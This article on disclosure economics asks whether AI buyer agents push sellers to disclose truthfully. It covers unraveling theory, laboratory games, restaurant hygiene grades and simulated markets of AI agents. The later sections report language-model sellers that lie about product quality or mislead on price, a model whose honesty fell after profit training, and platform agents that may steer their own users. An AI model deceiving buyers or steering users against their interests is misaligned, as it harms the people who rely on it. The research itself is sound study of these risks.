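# When AI Buyer Agents Force Sellers into Truthful Disclosure and When They Do Not

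## The claim that checking agents make honesty pay, and the argument behind it

A buyer agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that searches, compares or buys on behalf of a person or a firm. People use these agents to read car leases, haggle with dealers and rebook hotel rooms when the rate drops. They interest economists because they bear on an old problem, which is that sellers usually know more about what they sell than buyers do. George Akerlof worked out the consequences in 1970, with used cars as his example. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a "lemon" will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, so the average quality of the cars for sale falls, and the price falls with it.

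In October 2025 *The Economist* predicted that AI would close much of this gap. In a passage from "The end of the rip-off economy" posted on Hacker News, the magazine called the sellers' advantage "one of the most enduring distortions in modern capitalism" and argued that buyers with "a genius in their pocket" would be harder to mis-sell to. According to Wolsky's summary, *The End of the Rip-Off Economy*, the magazine's examples ranged from car leases to leaky taps, and it expected sellers to get smarter bots too. If *Information asymmetries*, a machine-written digest of the magazine's coverage on The world this wiki, has the figures right, about a quarter of American consumer spending goes on goods and services with severe information gaps, down from 30% at the turn of the millennium. The internet contributed to that decline. Carfax let buyers look up a used car's history, and ride-hailing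 apps ended needless taxi detours.

The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues make a fuller version of the case in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They start from transaction costs, which are the costs of using a market, such as learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side complied. Agents can do much of this at very low cost. A person samples a few options and skims the reviews, whereas an agent can read every review and cross-reference sources to find discrepancies. Shahidi and colleagues name used cars, insurance and legal services as markets where this would matter, and they expect agents to be less susceptible than people to puffery and selective disclosure. If agents then steadily steer demand towards better products, producers gain more from making what buyers want than from persuading them to buy something else.

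They hedge this claim considerably. Firms may respond with more elaborate price obfuscation, platforms will try to design pages that influence agents, and the economists who once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between shops were largely wrong.

The argument is also missing a step. Easy checking makes buyers harder to fool, but a seller facing a checking agent won't necessarily choose to be honest, because the seller could also keep quiet or lie more carefully. The reasoning for that step comes from a handful of papers published between 1978 and 1981, and it holds only under certain conditions.

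### Lying and keeping quiet

A seller makes a false claim by saying something untrue, and withholds by staying silent about a fact they know. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the difference with a one-ounce diamond. A seller who says it weighs two ounces is lying. A seller who says it weighs at least half an ounce, or who says nothing, is withholding without lying. The law forbids lies through antifraud rules and silence through disclosure mandates.

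Checking only works on verifiable claims, which the buyer or a third party can check and expose if false. A diamond's weight is verifiable, and so is the medical school a doctor graduated from. "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is not, because there is no agreed meaning of "best". Even an agent that checked every verifiable claim perfectly would have nothing to check when a seller offers vague praise or stays silent. Grossman's argument is about sellers who stay silent.

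### How silence unravels

Several economists arrived at the argument within about three years of each other. *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (Viscusi, 1978) used labour markets as the example. A price based on average quality underpays anyone above the average, so they seek certification, and the process "unravels from the top down". Grossman and Oliver Hart applied the idea to takeover bids in 1980, and Grossman extended it to product quality the next year. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) applied it to a salesman who can withhold any fact but cannot misreport one.

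A small example shows the mechanism, which economists call unraveling. A product comes in five qualities, 1 to 5, all equally common. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Each seller knows its product's quality and can prove it for free, and nobody can lie.

If every seller keeps quiet, buyers pay 3, the average quality. The seller of quality 5 can do better by proving it and collecting 5. Buyers then know that the silent sellers have qualities 1 to 4, so they pay them only the average, 2.5. At that price the seller of quality 4 prefers to disclose, and the price for silent sellers drops to 2. The seller of quality 3 then discloses, and the price drops to 1.5. The seller of quality 2 discloses and collects 2. Only the seller of quality 1 is left, so buyers pay 1 to any seller who says nothing. Sellers who can follow this reasoning disclose at once, without going through the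 rounds.

The table sets out the rounds, along with figures for two complications that come next.

| Sellers silent by choice | Price of silence | Best silent seller's price after disclosing | The same, minus a cost of 0.6 | Price of silence if half of all sellers have no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.00 | 5 | 4.4 | 3.00 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 | 4 | 3.4 | 2.78 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.63 |
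| 1, 2 | 1.50 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.57 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.67 |

Grossman showed that this argument holds even without rival sellers. Suppose a monopolist offers boxes that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples, and labels one "at least six apples". Buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven the seller would have written seven and charged more. Sensible buyers assume that a box with no label is empty. The seller anticipates this and prints the true number.

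Milgrom got the same result for the salesman. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman hides is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to show everything. Milgrom states that this requires the buyer to be able to tell when the salesman is holding something back, which amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

### Two ways the chain stops

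Suppose proof costs money, say 0.6 for an inspection. A seller of quality 5 nets 4.4 by disclosing, far more than the 3 it would get by staying quiet, and sellers of qualities 4 and 3 also gain by disclosing. A seller of quality 2 would net 1.4 by disclosing but gets 1.5 by staying quiet alongside quality 1. It therefore stays quiet, and disclosure stops there, with qualities 1 and 2 selling at the same price.

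The other obstacle is uncertainty about what a manager knows, which has nothing to do with money. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) uses this uncertainty to explain why managers withhold earnings forecasts whose release would change the share price but not future earnings. If some managers have no forecast and cannot prove it, a manager with a bad forecast can stay silent and pass for one of them.

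Suppose the five-quality example has ten sellers, two of each quality, one with evidence and one without. The five without evidence must stay silent. Among the other five, the seller of quality 5 discloses first, then 4, then 3. The seven silent sellers have qualities that add up to 18, so buyers pay each of them 18/7, or about 2.57. The sellers who could prove quality 2 or quality 1 therefore have no reason to disclose, and the one with quality 1 gets more than twice what the product is worth. Those who lose out include the honest seller of quality 5 who has no evidence and also gets 2.57.

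The more sellers lack evidence, the easier it is for a low-quality seller to hide among them by staying silent. With these numbers, a seller of quality 2 starts disclosing once fewer than one seller in six lacks evidence.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, showed that the two obstacles are the same obstacle. Give every seller a private cost of disclosure, *c*, which buyers cannot see. An inspection fee is a *c* that is equal for everybody. A seller with no evidence is a seller whose *c* is infinite. A seller of quality *x* discloses when *x − c* is at least *P*, the price of silence, and *P* has to match the sellers who are left:

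*P* = the average *x* among sellers for whom *x − c* is below *P*.

Both stopping points above satisfy this equation, but the inspection example also has a second solution. If buyers assume that every silent seller has quality 1 and pay 1, then a seller of quality 2 prefers to disclose and net 1.4, which makes the buyers' assumption correct. So the same market with the same fee can settle with either one or two qualities silent, depending on how buyers interpret silence.

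Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the outcome with the highest price for silence is the plausible one. Suppose buyers currently pay 1 for silence, and silent sellers suggest that buyers read it as "1 or 2" instead. Sellers of quality 1 would gain from the change (1.5 instead of 1), as would sellers of quality 2 (1.5 instead of 1.4), and no other sellers would want to join them. The suggestion is therefore believable, so buyers drop the stricter interpretation. By this rule, full disclosure is the plausible outcome only where no partial-disclosure outcome exists.

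They also show that full disclosure is possible exactly when no seller's cost exceeds the gap between that seller's value and the worst possible value. The condition hardly matters for the worst seller, since buyers can infer its value from its silence. For a seller of quality 2, one point above the bottom, a fee of 0.6 meets the condition and a fee of 1.2 does not. This contradicts the common claim that any cost of disclosure leads to strategic silence. When they fitted the model to companies' earnings forecasts, the estimated costs were high on average and varied a lot between firms, which helps explain why many firms publish bad news that a single fixed cost would have kept hidden.

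In practice, voluntary disclosure is patchy. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) mentions universities that publicised only the rankings in which they did well. In the paper's laboratory experiment, a good part of the problem was that buyers were not suspicious enough of sellers who disclosed nothing. Similarly, *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reports that when nutrition labelling was voluntary, makers of good products tended to label them and makers of bad ones often did not.

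### When a lie pays

All of this assumes that sellers cannot lie, which Grossman justified by pointing to guarantees. If a buyer can check a statement for free after the sale, an honest seller loses nothing by guaranteeing it, for example by promising to take the diamond back if it weighs less than stated. Buyers can then treat any statement without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. Where checking is unreliable or the guarantee is worth little, sellers can lie, and the argument has to account for what they gain by it.

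Say a lie adds a margin *D* to a sale that goes through undetected, costs the seller *L* when someone catches it, and has a probability *q* of being found out. The expected gain is (1 − *q*)*D* − *qL*. That is positive only while

*q* < *D* / (*D* + *L*).

With *D* = 20 and *L* = 30, the threshold is 20/50, or 40%. A lie earns the seller an average of 14 − 9 = 5 per attempt at a detection rate of 30%, and loses an average of 5 at 50%.

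*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulates an online marketplace in which language models write the listings and buyers prefer listings with more desirable attributes. A merchant who invents an attribute makes the listing more attractive as long as nobody notices.

Readers of the *Economist* article argued about whether chatbots are reliable enough for this to work. One objected that they always give an answer, correct or not. Another replied that pointing people in roughly the right direction would be enough. The formula partly supports the second reader, since a checker that misses half the lies is still good enough when *L* is 30. But the threshold depends heavily on *L*. A seller who can close the shop and reopen tomorrow under another name may lose only 2 when caught, which raises the threshold to 20/22, or about 91%. Better checking alone is unlikely to reach that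 level.

The relevant detection rate is also an average over all of the seller's customers. If agents catch 80% of lies and other customers catch none, lying stays profitable (at *D* = 20 and *L* = 30) until agents handle more than half of sales.

Experiments suggest that AI buyers catch many lies but miss some. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve AI buyers, in which one hidden owner controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. When three sellers were dishonest, they took less than 5% of revenue. When nine were, they took 10–17%, depending on which model did the buying. Extra software meant to make buyers more suspicious cut the dishonest sellers' share by roughly 30% when there were six of them, though some deception still got through. Buyers also bid less often as dishonest sellers became more common, because they increasingly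 passed on listings that looked wrong. They made about ten bids per round when there were three dishonest sellers and about six when there were nine.

### Search, experience and credence attributes

Whether *q* can be high depends on what kind of fact the claim is about. Phillip Nelson distinguished two kinds in 1970. Buyers can check search attributes, such as size or price, before purchase. They learn experience attributes, such as taste or durability, only by using the product. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence attributes, which buyers cannot judge even after using the product. The classic example is a car repair, where the owner can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part.

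One purchase can involve all three. A used car's engine size is a search attribute and its reliability is an experience attribute. Whether last year's gearbox replacement was necessary is a credence attribute for most owners, because they will never be able to tell.

Agents are most effective for search attributes, where the evidence is available before purchase. Buyers learn the truth about experience attributes only after paying, so honesty depends on refunds, reviews and the loss of repeat business. Grossman's solution to this problem was the warranty. The quality of a car's construction is hard to describe and verify, but anyone can see whether the car has broken down, so a guarantee against breakdown can stand in for a guarantee of quality. Buyers should then treat a partial warranty, like silence, as a bad sign.

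Buyers cannot observe credence attributes before or after purchase, so they have nothing to react to, but a third party can help. *Quality Signaling through Certification* (Auriol and Schilizzi, 2003), written with agricultural seed in mind, describes certification as a way to turn credence attributes into search attributes, since a buyer who cannot judge the seed can look for the label. The paper also finds that the cost of making a certificate credible pushes the market towards a few large firms. Certification also requires the buyer to trust the certifier.

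### Eight conditions, and what an agent can do about them

Sellers disclose honestly and fully, on this theory, if:

1. Evidence about quality exists before the purchase.
2. Someone catches or punishes lies and forgeries often enough that they do not pay.
3. Buyers know that the seller holds the evidence.
4. Showing the evidence is cheap.
5. Buyers read silence as bad news.
6. Buyers agree on what is better.

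Handing the checking over to software adds two more:

7. The checker serves the buyer.
8. Checkers err independently of one another, so that one catches what another misses.

Reading silence as bad news is probably the easiest of these for an agent to change. A person has to remember to be suspicious every time and notice what is missing. An agent can work from a list of what a listing should contain and assume the worst plausible value for each gap. This might even help with the two-outcome problem in Bertomeu and colleagues' model, where the strict interpretation of silence fails because sellers persuade buyers to abandon it, since software with a fixed rule would not be persuaded. That is an inference from the model, and nobody has shown it in a real market.

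Agents also make evidence easier to communicate. Grossman's ulcer specialist could not explain a research record to a patient without "four years' worth of medical school training", but could explain it to a buyer agent that already has that training. Milgrom studied a buyer who can take in only *k* facts out of *N*, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the *k* most favourable ones. With an agent that can read all *N*, the seller can no longer use the buyer's limited capacity as an excuse for withholding the rest. But agents do not reduce an inspector's fee or a seller's fear that competitors will read the disclosure too.

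An agent can raise the detection rate *q* for lies, but the penalty *L* comes from refund rules, courts and marketplaces that can keep a banned seller from coming back. Sellers also have AI tools, which lower the cost of a convincing forgery.

Cheaper checking can also leave buyers worse informed. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) models a sender who must pay to produce public evidence and an audience that can pay to check the truth. Unlike the sellers above, the sender decides how much evidence to produce before knowing what it will show. Private checks hurt the sender when people who were about to accept discover a problem, and help when people who were about to refuse discover that the product is good. As checking gets cheaper, the sender may save money by leaving it to the audience, as when a manufacturer that would have paid for a published safety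 test lets customers investigate on their own. For some range of costs, the sender stops producing public evidence altogether. People then check more often than before, but every type of receiver ends up worse informed and worse off, and the sender loses as well. The number of checks that agents perform is therefore a poor measure of how well informed their owners are.

Agents can do less to ensure that evidence exists. They can pool customers' experience, so that the next buyer can look up an attribute that earlier buyers could learn only by using the product, but they cannot inspect a product that nobody has tested. Buyers may also not know whether a seller holds evidence. An agent can help somewhat by learning which records every seller of a given product is bound to have, and rejecting a seller's claim not to have them. But a seller who expects to be asked for a test result can avoid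 running the test, which Jin and colleagues list among the known reasons for incomplete disclosure.

Agents cannot make buyers agree on which products are better. Grossman assumed that all buyers are identical and rank qualities the same way. Suppose instead that half of mattress buyers want a firm one and half a soft one, that each would pay 2 for the right kind and 1 for the wrong kind, and that production costs nothing. If all makers are silent, buyers expect even odds and everyone pays 1.5. A maker who announces "firm" can charge 2 and lose half the customers, or charge 1 and keep them all. Either way the maker earns an average of 1 per buyer, which is less than the 1.5 from staying silent, so no maker starts the chain of disclosure. Agents may move markets further from Grossman's assumption, because Shahidi and colleagues expect better matching of products to tastes to make products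 less interchangeable.

The last two conditions could get worse as agents spread. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish the agent a user brings from the "bowling-shoe" agent a shopping platform lends out, which may steer its user towards choices that suit the platform. Shahidi told LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, that either kind could dominate, depending on what firms build and what access regulators protect.

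Suppose ten agents check the same listing, each has a 20% chance of spotting the lie, and one discovery is enough to expose the seller. If their mistakes are unrelated, the seller has an 89% chance of being caught. If all ten run on one model and share its blind spots, the chance stays at 20%. With a break-even chance of 40%, the lie is profitable only when the agents share blind spots.

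## Sellers who stay silent: a laboratory game and restaurant hygiene grades

The unraveling argument assumes that buyers treat silence as bad news. Jin and colleagues tested whether people do this, using a game in which nobody could lie. They ran it at Harvard Business School, circulated the results in 2015 and published them in 2021. The 324 participants, most of them undergraduates, each played 45 rounds.

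In every round the computer paired players anonymously and drew a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. One player, the sender, saw the number and chose to report it or skip. The other player, the receiver, then saw the true number or a blank, and knew that a blank meant the sender had skipped. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of a half.

Receivers earned more when they guessed accurately, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. If *b* is the number and *a* is the guess, the receiver got 110 − 20|*b* − *a*|^1.4 points and the sender got 110 − 20(5 − *a*)^1.4. The sender got 110 points for a guess of 5 and 17 for a guess of 2, but lost 29 for a guess of 1. Players could look up these payoffs in a table.

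This game is the five-quality market from the previous section, with free proof and evidence available to every seller. Theory predicts that every sender with a 2 or higher reports it, and that receivers guess 1 whenever a sender reports nothing.

Senders came close to the prediction only for high numbers. They disclosed 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s a little over 80% of the time, but they disclosed only 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s. Receivers who saw a blank guessed about 2.25 on average without feedback between rounds and 1.90 with it. Both averages were well above 1 and above the average hidden number, which was 1.7 to 1.8. Of the 2,573 blanks, just over half hid a 1, about a third hid a 2, and only 6% hid a 4 or a 5.

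### Feedback helped and switching roles did not

Jin and colleagues split the players into three groups. Some kept one role throughout the session and got no feedback. Others got no feedback but could change roles every round. The rest also changed roles, and after each round they learned the true number, whether the sender had reported it, what the receiver had guessed and their own earnings.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
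|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 114 | 120 | 90 |
| Share of 2s disclosed | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Average guess after a blank | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average number hidden | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| Average number hidden, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |

Surprisingly, changing roles made almost no difference. A player who had just withheld a 2 as a sender could become a receiver in the next round and still guess too high when the sender reported nothing. Feedback worked much better. By the last 15 rounds, receivers who got it had almost stopped guessing too high, and senders in that group moved towards the theory's prediction, revealing all but the lowest numbers.

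After round 45, the researchers showed players in the two changing-role groups how often senders had reported and hidden each number, which was enough to calculate the exact average number behind a blank. The players' guesses did not improve over the next five rounds and, if anything, rose slightly. People seem to learn more from finding out that their own last guess was too high than from seeing a table of statistics.

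Higher stakes didn't help either. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten for a final decision, receivers still lost about 9% of what the best guess would have earned them, compared with about 10% before. Another 84 players, who used ten numbers instead of five, made the same mistake, guessing 3.4 on average after a blank when the hidden numbers averaged 2.6.

### Why hiding a 2 was the right move

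Failure to think the problem through does not explain most of the withheld 2s. A sender who reported a 2 could expect a guess of about 2, while one who withheld it could expect a guess of about 2.25 in the groups without feedback. Jin and colleagues calculate that a sender who cares only about average earnings should withhold a 2. A sender with a 1 gains far more by withholding it, because that raises the guess by more than a point. About one in five senders with a 3 withheld it, which was a mistake.

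Senders seem to have understood how receivers responded to blanks. After the last round, the researchers asked the players what they thought receivers had guessed on blanks. In the two groups without feedback, the answers averaged 2.27 and 2.14, while the actual guesses averaged 2.24 and 2.28. More than 85% of senders' decisions were consistent with their own stated beliefs.

Receivers' beliefs were less accurate. In the groups without feedback, they thought senders had disclosed about 27% of 2s, but senders had disclosed about 42%. They also underestimated how often senders disclosed 3s. A receiver who thinks senders often hide middling numbers has less reason to assume that a blank means a low number.

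Jin and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each buyer's guesses to measure how far that person ignored what the seller's silence implied. Most buyers either ignored it almost entirely or took it almost fully into account. The average guess of 2.25 is therefore better read as a mixture of sceptical buyers and naive ones, whom the sellers were exploiting, than as a sign that most buyers were slightly careless.

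### Replacing the receiver with a sceptical machine

Suppose software plays the receiver and guesses 1 after every blank. Against these senders that guess is slightly too low, because about half the blanks hid a higher number. Averaged over all the numbers that senders hid, it would still have earned about 91 points, compared with 94 for the best available guess, 1.5. A receiver who ignored the silence completely would have guessed 3 and earned about 74.

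A sender with a 2 now loses 29 points by skipping and gains 17 by reporting. Even if only a fifth of receivers were machines guessing 1 and the rest still guessed 2.25, the average guess after a blank would fall to 2.0, and a sender with a 2 would no longer gain by skipping. This calculation is rough and depends on senders knowing that some receivers are machines. Still, a fifth is much smaller than the share needed to deter lying in the earlier example, where agents had to handle more than half of sales.

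An AI buyer also has to change what human sellers do, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. In *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling*, Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) replaced the human buyer, in this case an employer, with a formula that could not be naive. The players were workers in groups of six, each with a known productivity, and each decided whether to reveal it to the employer. Workers who disclosed were paid their productivity minus a fee of 100, and each silent worker was paid the true average productivity of the silent group.

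In one of the three markets, theory predicts that every worker except the least productive will disclose, a rate of 83%, but only 53% of workers did. The table below shows where disclosure fell short. The third column assumes that all the more productive workers have already disclosed.

| Worker's productivity | Pay after disclosing | Pay for staying silent | Share who disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
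| 607 | 507 | 483 | 85% |
| 582 | 482 | 458 | 81% |
| 551 | 451 | 427 | 65% |
| 510 | 410 | 386 | 44% |
| 448 | 348 | 324 | 32% |
| 200 | 100 | 200 | 10% |

Each of the top five workers gains about 24 points by disclosing, yet disclosure falls from 85% to 32% among them. The workers differ in how much they have to assume about each other. The worker with 607 should disclose regardless of what the others do. The worker with 582 should disclose only if the first one does, since otherwise staying silent earns 483 points, one more than disclosing. The worker with 448 has to trust that four other people have worked this out. Economists call this limited depth of reasoning, or "level-k" reasoning, where *k* is the number of steps a person thinks ahead.

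The fee makes the chain of disclosure fragile. If disclosure were free, the workers with 582, 551 and 510 would all gain from disclosing even if everybody else stayed silent, because all three are above the overall average of 483. With a fee of 100, only the top worker gains from disclosing regardless of what the others do, and one hesitant worker near the top can stop the process for everyone below. The fee can't explain the gap between the predicted 83% and the observed 53%, because the prediction already takes it into account.

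Privacy also affected disclosure. In the version above, the researchers described productivity as the worker's health and disclosure as buying a health certificate. When they called productivity simply a number, disclosure in this market rose to 62%.

Ten years later, the same team tested two ways to increase disclosure. In *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) gave some groups five minutes in which players could see everyone else's current choice and what they would earn by disclosing or staying silent. Players could change their choices as often as they liked, and only the final choice counted, so nobody had to predict what the others would do. Some groups also faced a lower fee. Each change raised disclosure, though the statistical evidence for one of them was weak, and with both together 95% of workers disclosed.

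The computerised employer in these experiments was accurate, but it did not assume the worst about silent workers. If it had paid them 200, the lowest productivity in the group, each of the top five workers would have earned at least 348 by disclosing, whatever the others did. They would not have needed to predict the others' choices, so a buyer agent with a harsh and well-known rule about silence might succeed where an accurate one failed. Competition weakens the rule, because as long as some good workers stay silent, a rival employer who pays the average can hire them and the harsh one can't.

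### Whether AI buyers are sceptical

No one appears to have run the Jin, Luca and Martin game with a language model as the receiver. The closest substitute is MixTalk, a persuasion game between language models introduced in *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026). One model, the sender, plays a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or the seller of a used car. It knows 12 or 24 facts about itself or its product, half of them checkable. It chooses which facts to state and writes a short message, and each statement slightly reduces its payoff. The other model can check a few of the statements, which reduces its own payoff, and then estimates every fact, including the ones left out. If a reliable check exposes a lie, the sender's reward for persuasion drops to zero.

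Mahmud and colleagues also ran a version close to a pure disclosure game, in which the receiver automatically saw the truth about any fact the sender chose to state. The sender was xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and the receiver was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The sender largely stopped lying and instead stated only favourable facts, much as the students at Harvard did. Checking still helped the receiver, which estimated the facts more accurately than in the standard game.

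Receivers penalized omissions only slightly. Mahmud and colleagues measured "pessimism", or how far below the normal average a receiver placed the facts that the sender had left out. With 12 facts, the five models scored from 0.03 to 0.10. With 24 facts, senders left out half or more of what mattered to them, but Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini scored between −0.02 and 0, so they treated a missing fact as an average one. Receivers were also less pessimistic in the disclosure version, where an omission is most informative, than in the version where the sender could say anything without being checked.

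This doesn't prove that language models are naive, for two reasons. Receivers were instructed to assume the normal average for a missing fact if they had no relevant information, so a model that marked it down had to recognise for itself that the omission was informative. Statements also cost the sender something, so some omissions were innocent. A fairer test would drop both features. The results do suggest that models don't by default show the extreme scepticism the theory requires, and that whoever writes an agent's instructions can easily switch off its scepticism by accident. Most of the models were small or fast versions from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

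A second study measures a related weakness, how readily AI buyers believe statements they can't check. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models haggled over cheap goods such as rice, soap and canned tuna. Their claims concerned prices, not quality. Each side had a private limit, the lowest price the seller would take or the highest the buyer would pay, and they exchanged offers and messages for up to six rounds. In one example, a seller whose limit was $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price.

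Another model, GPT-5.2, was given the true limits, read the transcripts, and scored both sides from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 2 means withholding without lying. For credulity, 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust without pushing back. The table covers the trials in which the seller knew both limits and the buyer knew only its own limit and the range the seller's would fall in. The same model played buyer and seller.

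| Model | Seller's honesty | Buyer's credulity | Buyer's share of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 2.58 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 2.28 | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 2.25 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 2.48 | 58% |

Sellers misled buyers, who were somewhat too trusting. Yet the last column shows that the buyers took most of the gains, although bargaining theory predicts that the better-informed side will, and the buyers were the worse-informed side. Miceli-Barone and colleagues examined the offers to find out why. Uninformed agents opened with extreme demands, beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of trials, because they didn't know that limit. Informed agents made more moderate opening offers and conceded more. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the offers, GPT-5.2 buyers lost about half of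 their advantage. So the buyers' protection came largely from extreme opening bids, and it's not clear that it would carry over to a shop with fixed prices, where the buyer's only defence is to judge the claims correctly.

The seller's honesty is not robust to training either. When the researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit as a seller, with no reward for deception itself, its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72. In one version, the average price rose above the most the buyer was supposed to pay, so an untrained buyer lost money on the deal.

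The scores need some caution, though their ordering is more trustworthy than their levels. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in almost the same order for honesty but drew the line between lying and misleading in a different place. One of the researchers did the human check alone, on 20 trials. The scores also don't show how the same models would treat information missing from a listing, because the experiments involved private price limits, which no seller can be expected to prove.

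### Hygiene grades in the window

Restaurant hygiene grades come about as close to the ideal conditions as a real market gets. An inspector has already checked the kitchen, posting the grade costs almost nothing, everyone knows the restaurant has been graded, and nobody prefers a dirty kitchen. Yet, as Jin and colleagues note, many restaurants did not post their grades until the law required it.

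Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, studied Maricopa County, Arizona, which introduced voluntary hygiene grades from A to D in 2011. Only 58% of later inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with better results generally disclosed more, as the theory predicts, but among those that earned an A, the cleanest were less likely to post it than those that barely qualified.

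Their explanation is countersignaling. A restaurant with an excellent reputation may stay silent because it doesn't need the card, while one that barely earned an A posts its grade to set itself apart from the Bs. If that's right, silence could indicate either a poor grade or an excellent reputation, and an agent that read every missing grade as a D would have turned diners away from some of the best kitchens in the county. The mistake would probably not last, since a clean restaurant that was losing customers could post its card. But a restaurant whose regulars never consult an agent would have no reason to post.

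Where a health department publishes its inspection reports, an agent can simply read them, whatever the restaurant hangs in its window. A person choosing somewhere for lunch is unlikely to look up the reports for twenty places, but an agent can do it in seconds. This makes the unraveling argument unnecessary but doesn't confirm it, because the information reaches the buyer without any decision by the seller.

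Los Angeles County took the other route and in 1998 introduced letter-grade cards for restaurants to display. Jin and Leslie (2003) reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose, diners became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. They argued that diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not account for the whole improvement, so kitchens must have become cleaner as well. The study became a standard argument for disclosure laws.

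In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) disputed the health result. They extended the hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors have to report, and the 20% fall did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in Southern California's history had begun before the county introduced the cards, which makes a before-and-after comparison unreliable. When they ran the same test on other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. This is strong evidence against the claim that the cards kept people out of hospital, but it doesn't show that diners or restaurants ignored them.

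One reason a grade might change behaviour without changing health is that it measures cleanliness poorly. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, concentrating on San Diego and New York. In San Diego nearly every restaurant got an A. In New York a restaurant's score at one inspection poorly predicted how clean it would be at a later one, and disputes over grades diverted inspectors from the restaurants that posed the greatest risk. Grades drifted upwards even though the inspectors worked for the public and not, like some certifiers, for the businesses they judged.

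Grade inflation like San Diego's defeats even a sceptical buyer. Suppose every restaurant with an A posts it and every agent avoids those that post nothing. Unraveling is then complete and nobody has lied, but the diner still can't tell clean kitchens from mediocre ones because both have an A. To tell them apart, the agent would need the list of violations, if the inspector recorded one.

New York's problem is noise, which software can reduce more easily because it can average scores from many inspections, while a diner sees one card. Suppose, for illustration, that scores from two inspections of the same kitchen have a correlation of 0.1. Lasting differences between kitchens would then account for 10% of the variation in single scores and about 36% of the variation in five-inspection averages. An agent would learn more from the average than from the card, but most of the variation in the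 averages would still be due to chance.

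## Buyer ratings and staked warrants in simulated markets of AI agents

Buyers cannot check experience attributes, such as how long a battery lasts, before the sale, so whatever keeps the seller honest has to happen afterwards. Online marketplaces rely heavily on buyer ratings, which drive future customers away from dishonest sellers. Marshall Van Alstyne of Boston University has proposed adding a truth warrant, which is money a seller stakes on a claim and loses if the claim proves false. The idea grew out of work on fake news. *Truth warrants*, a Boston University dissertation, reports three large studies in which social media users shared higher-quality news when they could take financial responsibility for it.

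*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen et al., 2026) compares ratings alone with ratings plus warrants in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o play all ten sellers and all ten buyers for ten rounds.

### What a lie earns

In each round a seller has $18 to spend on making goods. A high-quality unit costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to a buyer. A low-quality unit costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The platform fixes the prices, so a seller can get a better margin only by misrepresenting a product. Buyers see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's count of thumbs up and down. They discover the true quality on delivery and then rate the seller, and the ratings become public after a delay.

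In the market with warrants, a seller can also stake $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer who receives a low-quality unit can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8.

| What the seller does | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high | 4 | 4 |
| Sells low quality as low | 1 | 1 |
| Sells low quality as high | 6 | −4 |
| Sells high quality as low | −1 | 9 |
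| Sells low quality as high with a warrant, and a buyer challenges | −2 | 3 |

Without warrants, a seller earns more per unit by lying about quality than by being honest. The seller can also make more units, because an $18 budget covers nine low-quality units or four high-quality ones. Lei and colleagues calculate a profit of $54 for a round of lying on every unit and $16 for a round of honest high-quality sales, assuming that every unit sells, as it did in their experiment. If all ten sellers lied on every unit, some goods would go unsold, because the sellers would be offering $720 worth to buyers with $600 in total, but lying would still be much more profitable.

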